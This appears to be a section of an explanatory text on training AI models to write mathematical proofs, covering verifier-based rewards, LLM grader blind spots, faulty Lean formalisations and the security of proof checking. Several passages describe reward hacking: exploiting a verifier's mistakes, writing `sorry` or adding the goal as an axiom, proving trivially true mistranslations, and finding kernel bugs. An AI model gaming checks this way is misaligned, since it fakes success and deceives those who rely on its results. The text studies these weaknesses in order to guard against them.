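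The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. Someone who compared only the grades would have seen no improvement. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, whose scores had also been part of the reward, so some of the increase may come from analyses that exploit its mistakes.

The generator, the model that writes the proofs, also has to grade them. Without training for this, it tended to grade its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which depends on the grade and the quality of the analysis. The table shows the highest possible reward in each case.

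| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof does better if it reports this, and better still if it can repair the flaws it has detected.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and experts took longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported problem. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no reported problem was confirmed. These scores replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. In quality checks, they agreed well with expert judgment, but a proof would still be labelled correct in the training data if its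 only errors were ones the verifier always misses.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues don't report results for the same model trained on final answers and given the same search, so we can't tell how much of this success comes from rewarding proofs.

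### What a panel of graders can miss

Other developers soon adopted the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applied the same search to a 30-billion-parameter model. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a much larger model with largely the same reward, minus the self-assessment component. Their system combined this model with two related ones and took part officially in the 2026 IMO. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal cutoff.

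The system's own graders and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both estimated about 32 points. The whole gap between these estimates and the official score came from two problems, and the official graders gave each of them one point. Models from four developers had overrated the same proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues call a "shared blind spot".

During its search, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments from two of its models gave full marks. The researchers tested this rule on 300 proofs, using the jury's verdicts as the truth:

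| Full marks required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule makes sense for a search, because a rejected proof can still be revised or submitted later, whereas accepting a false one ends the work on that problem. Even so, a false-acceptance rate of 1.1% matters when correct proofs are rare. If 1% of a model's proofs were correct and these rates applied, only about 15% of the accepted proofs would be correct. The real figure could be higher, since many of the 300 proofs were hard to judge, or lower, since mistakes that the jury and the panel both made weren't counted.

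An explicit counterexample refutes the best possible value given in one accepted proof. The proof had received full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more from a third model. The jury caught the error, so models trained differently can sometimes correct one another.

Planted errors allow a more direct test. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) inserted mistakes into correct solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared the grades given by 20 models with those given by human experts. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other, and no model agreed with the experts that well. The experts were an imperfect standard, since they gave the same grade on a scale from 0 to 7 58% of the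 time and came within one point 85% of the time.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean doesn't have this weakness, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean. Lean can check that 3 × 14 − 5 = 37, but not that the minibus problem calls for subtraction, so it would also accept a proof of the incorrect translation 3 × 14 + 5 = 47.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and contains its boundary points.) One Lean version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. That version is false because a function on the empty set has no maximum, so a model could try to prove it indefinitely without earning a reward. Another version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". In the theorem, there is a point x where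 f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every point y. In the reversed version, for every y there is an x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. A model could earn full reward for proving this version without using continuity.

How often this happens depends heavily on the translator. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to search and Lean's error messages, produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of them. Two language models judged that only 57.7% kept the original meaning. Human reviewers checked every translation that compiled but failed this test, and confirmed translation errors for 23.8% of all the statements.

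Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in valid translations, but nearly half of that gain failed the check for whether the meaning was preserved. Compilation is therefore another outcome check with false positives. Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review by two other AI systems found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 it rejected.

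Such mismatches also affect benchmarks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found MiniF2F problems that originally required finding a solution, but whose Lean versions include the solution and require only a proof. This makes the task easier, so a MiniF2F score doesn't always show how well a model would solve the original problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists many variants of the benchmark and notes that papers rarely record which one they used.

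Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026, teams of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. The only Lean that humans wrote was the theorem's one-line statement, and a program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

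The checking process has to be secure as well. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, so a model rewarded only for compiling could earn the reward without proving anything. An author can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

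The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. The bug didn't affect checks with comparator. A policy under strong pressure to earn reward might find such a flaw by trial and error, so b = 0 depends on the whole checking system, not just Lean's logic.

### The thinking before the proof

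A model often reasons in ordinary language before it writes a proof, and Lean does not check that reasoning. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trains a model on logic problems stated in ordinary language. The model first writes a free-form analysis, then a series of formal steps. Each step gives a conclusion, the earlier lines it depends on and the rule that justifies it. A program can check these steps, but the analysis lacks this structure.

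The finished proof is the final answer produced by the thinking that came before it, so a reward for an accepted proof is an outcome reward for that thinking. It can produce false positives, because confused thinking can still end in a valid proof. The same can happen when graders of ordinary-language proofs see only the finished solution.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* prints excerpts from the reasoning of the agents that proved the theorem. One agent planned a proof around a claim about the denominators of certain coefficients, and dropped the plan when another agent pointed out that the claim was false. Another misremembered the number of classes in an algebraic structure as one, noticed that a formula didn't fit, and corrected the number to two. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in these excerpts, but the validity of the final proof doesn't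 depend on them.
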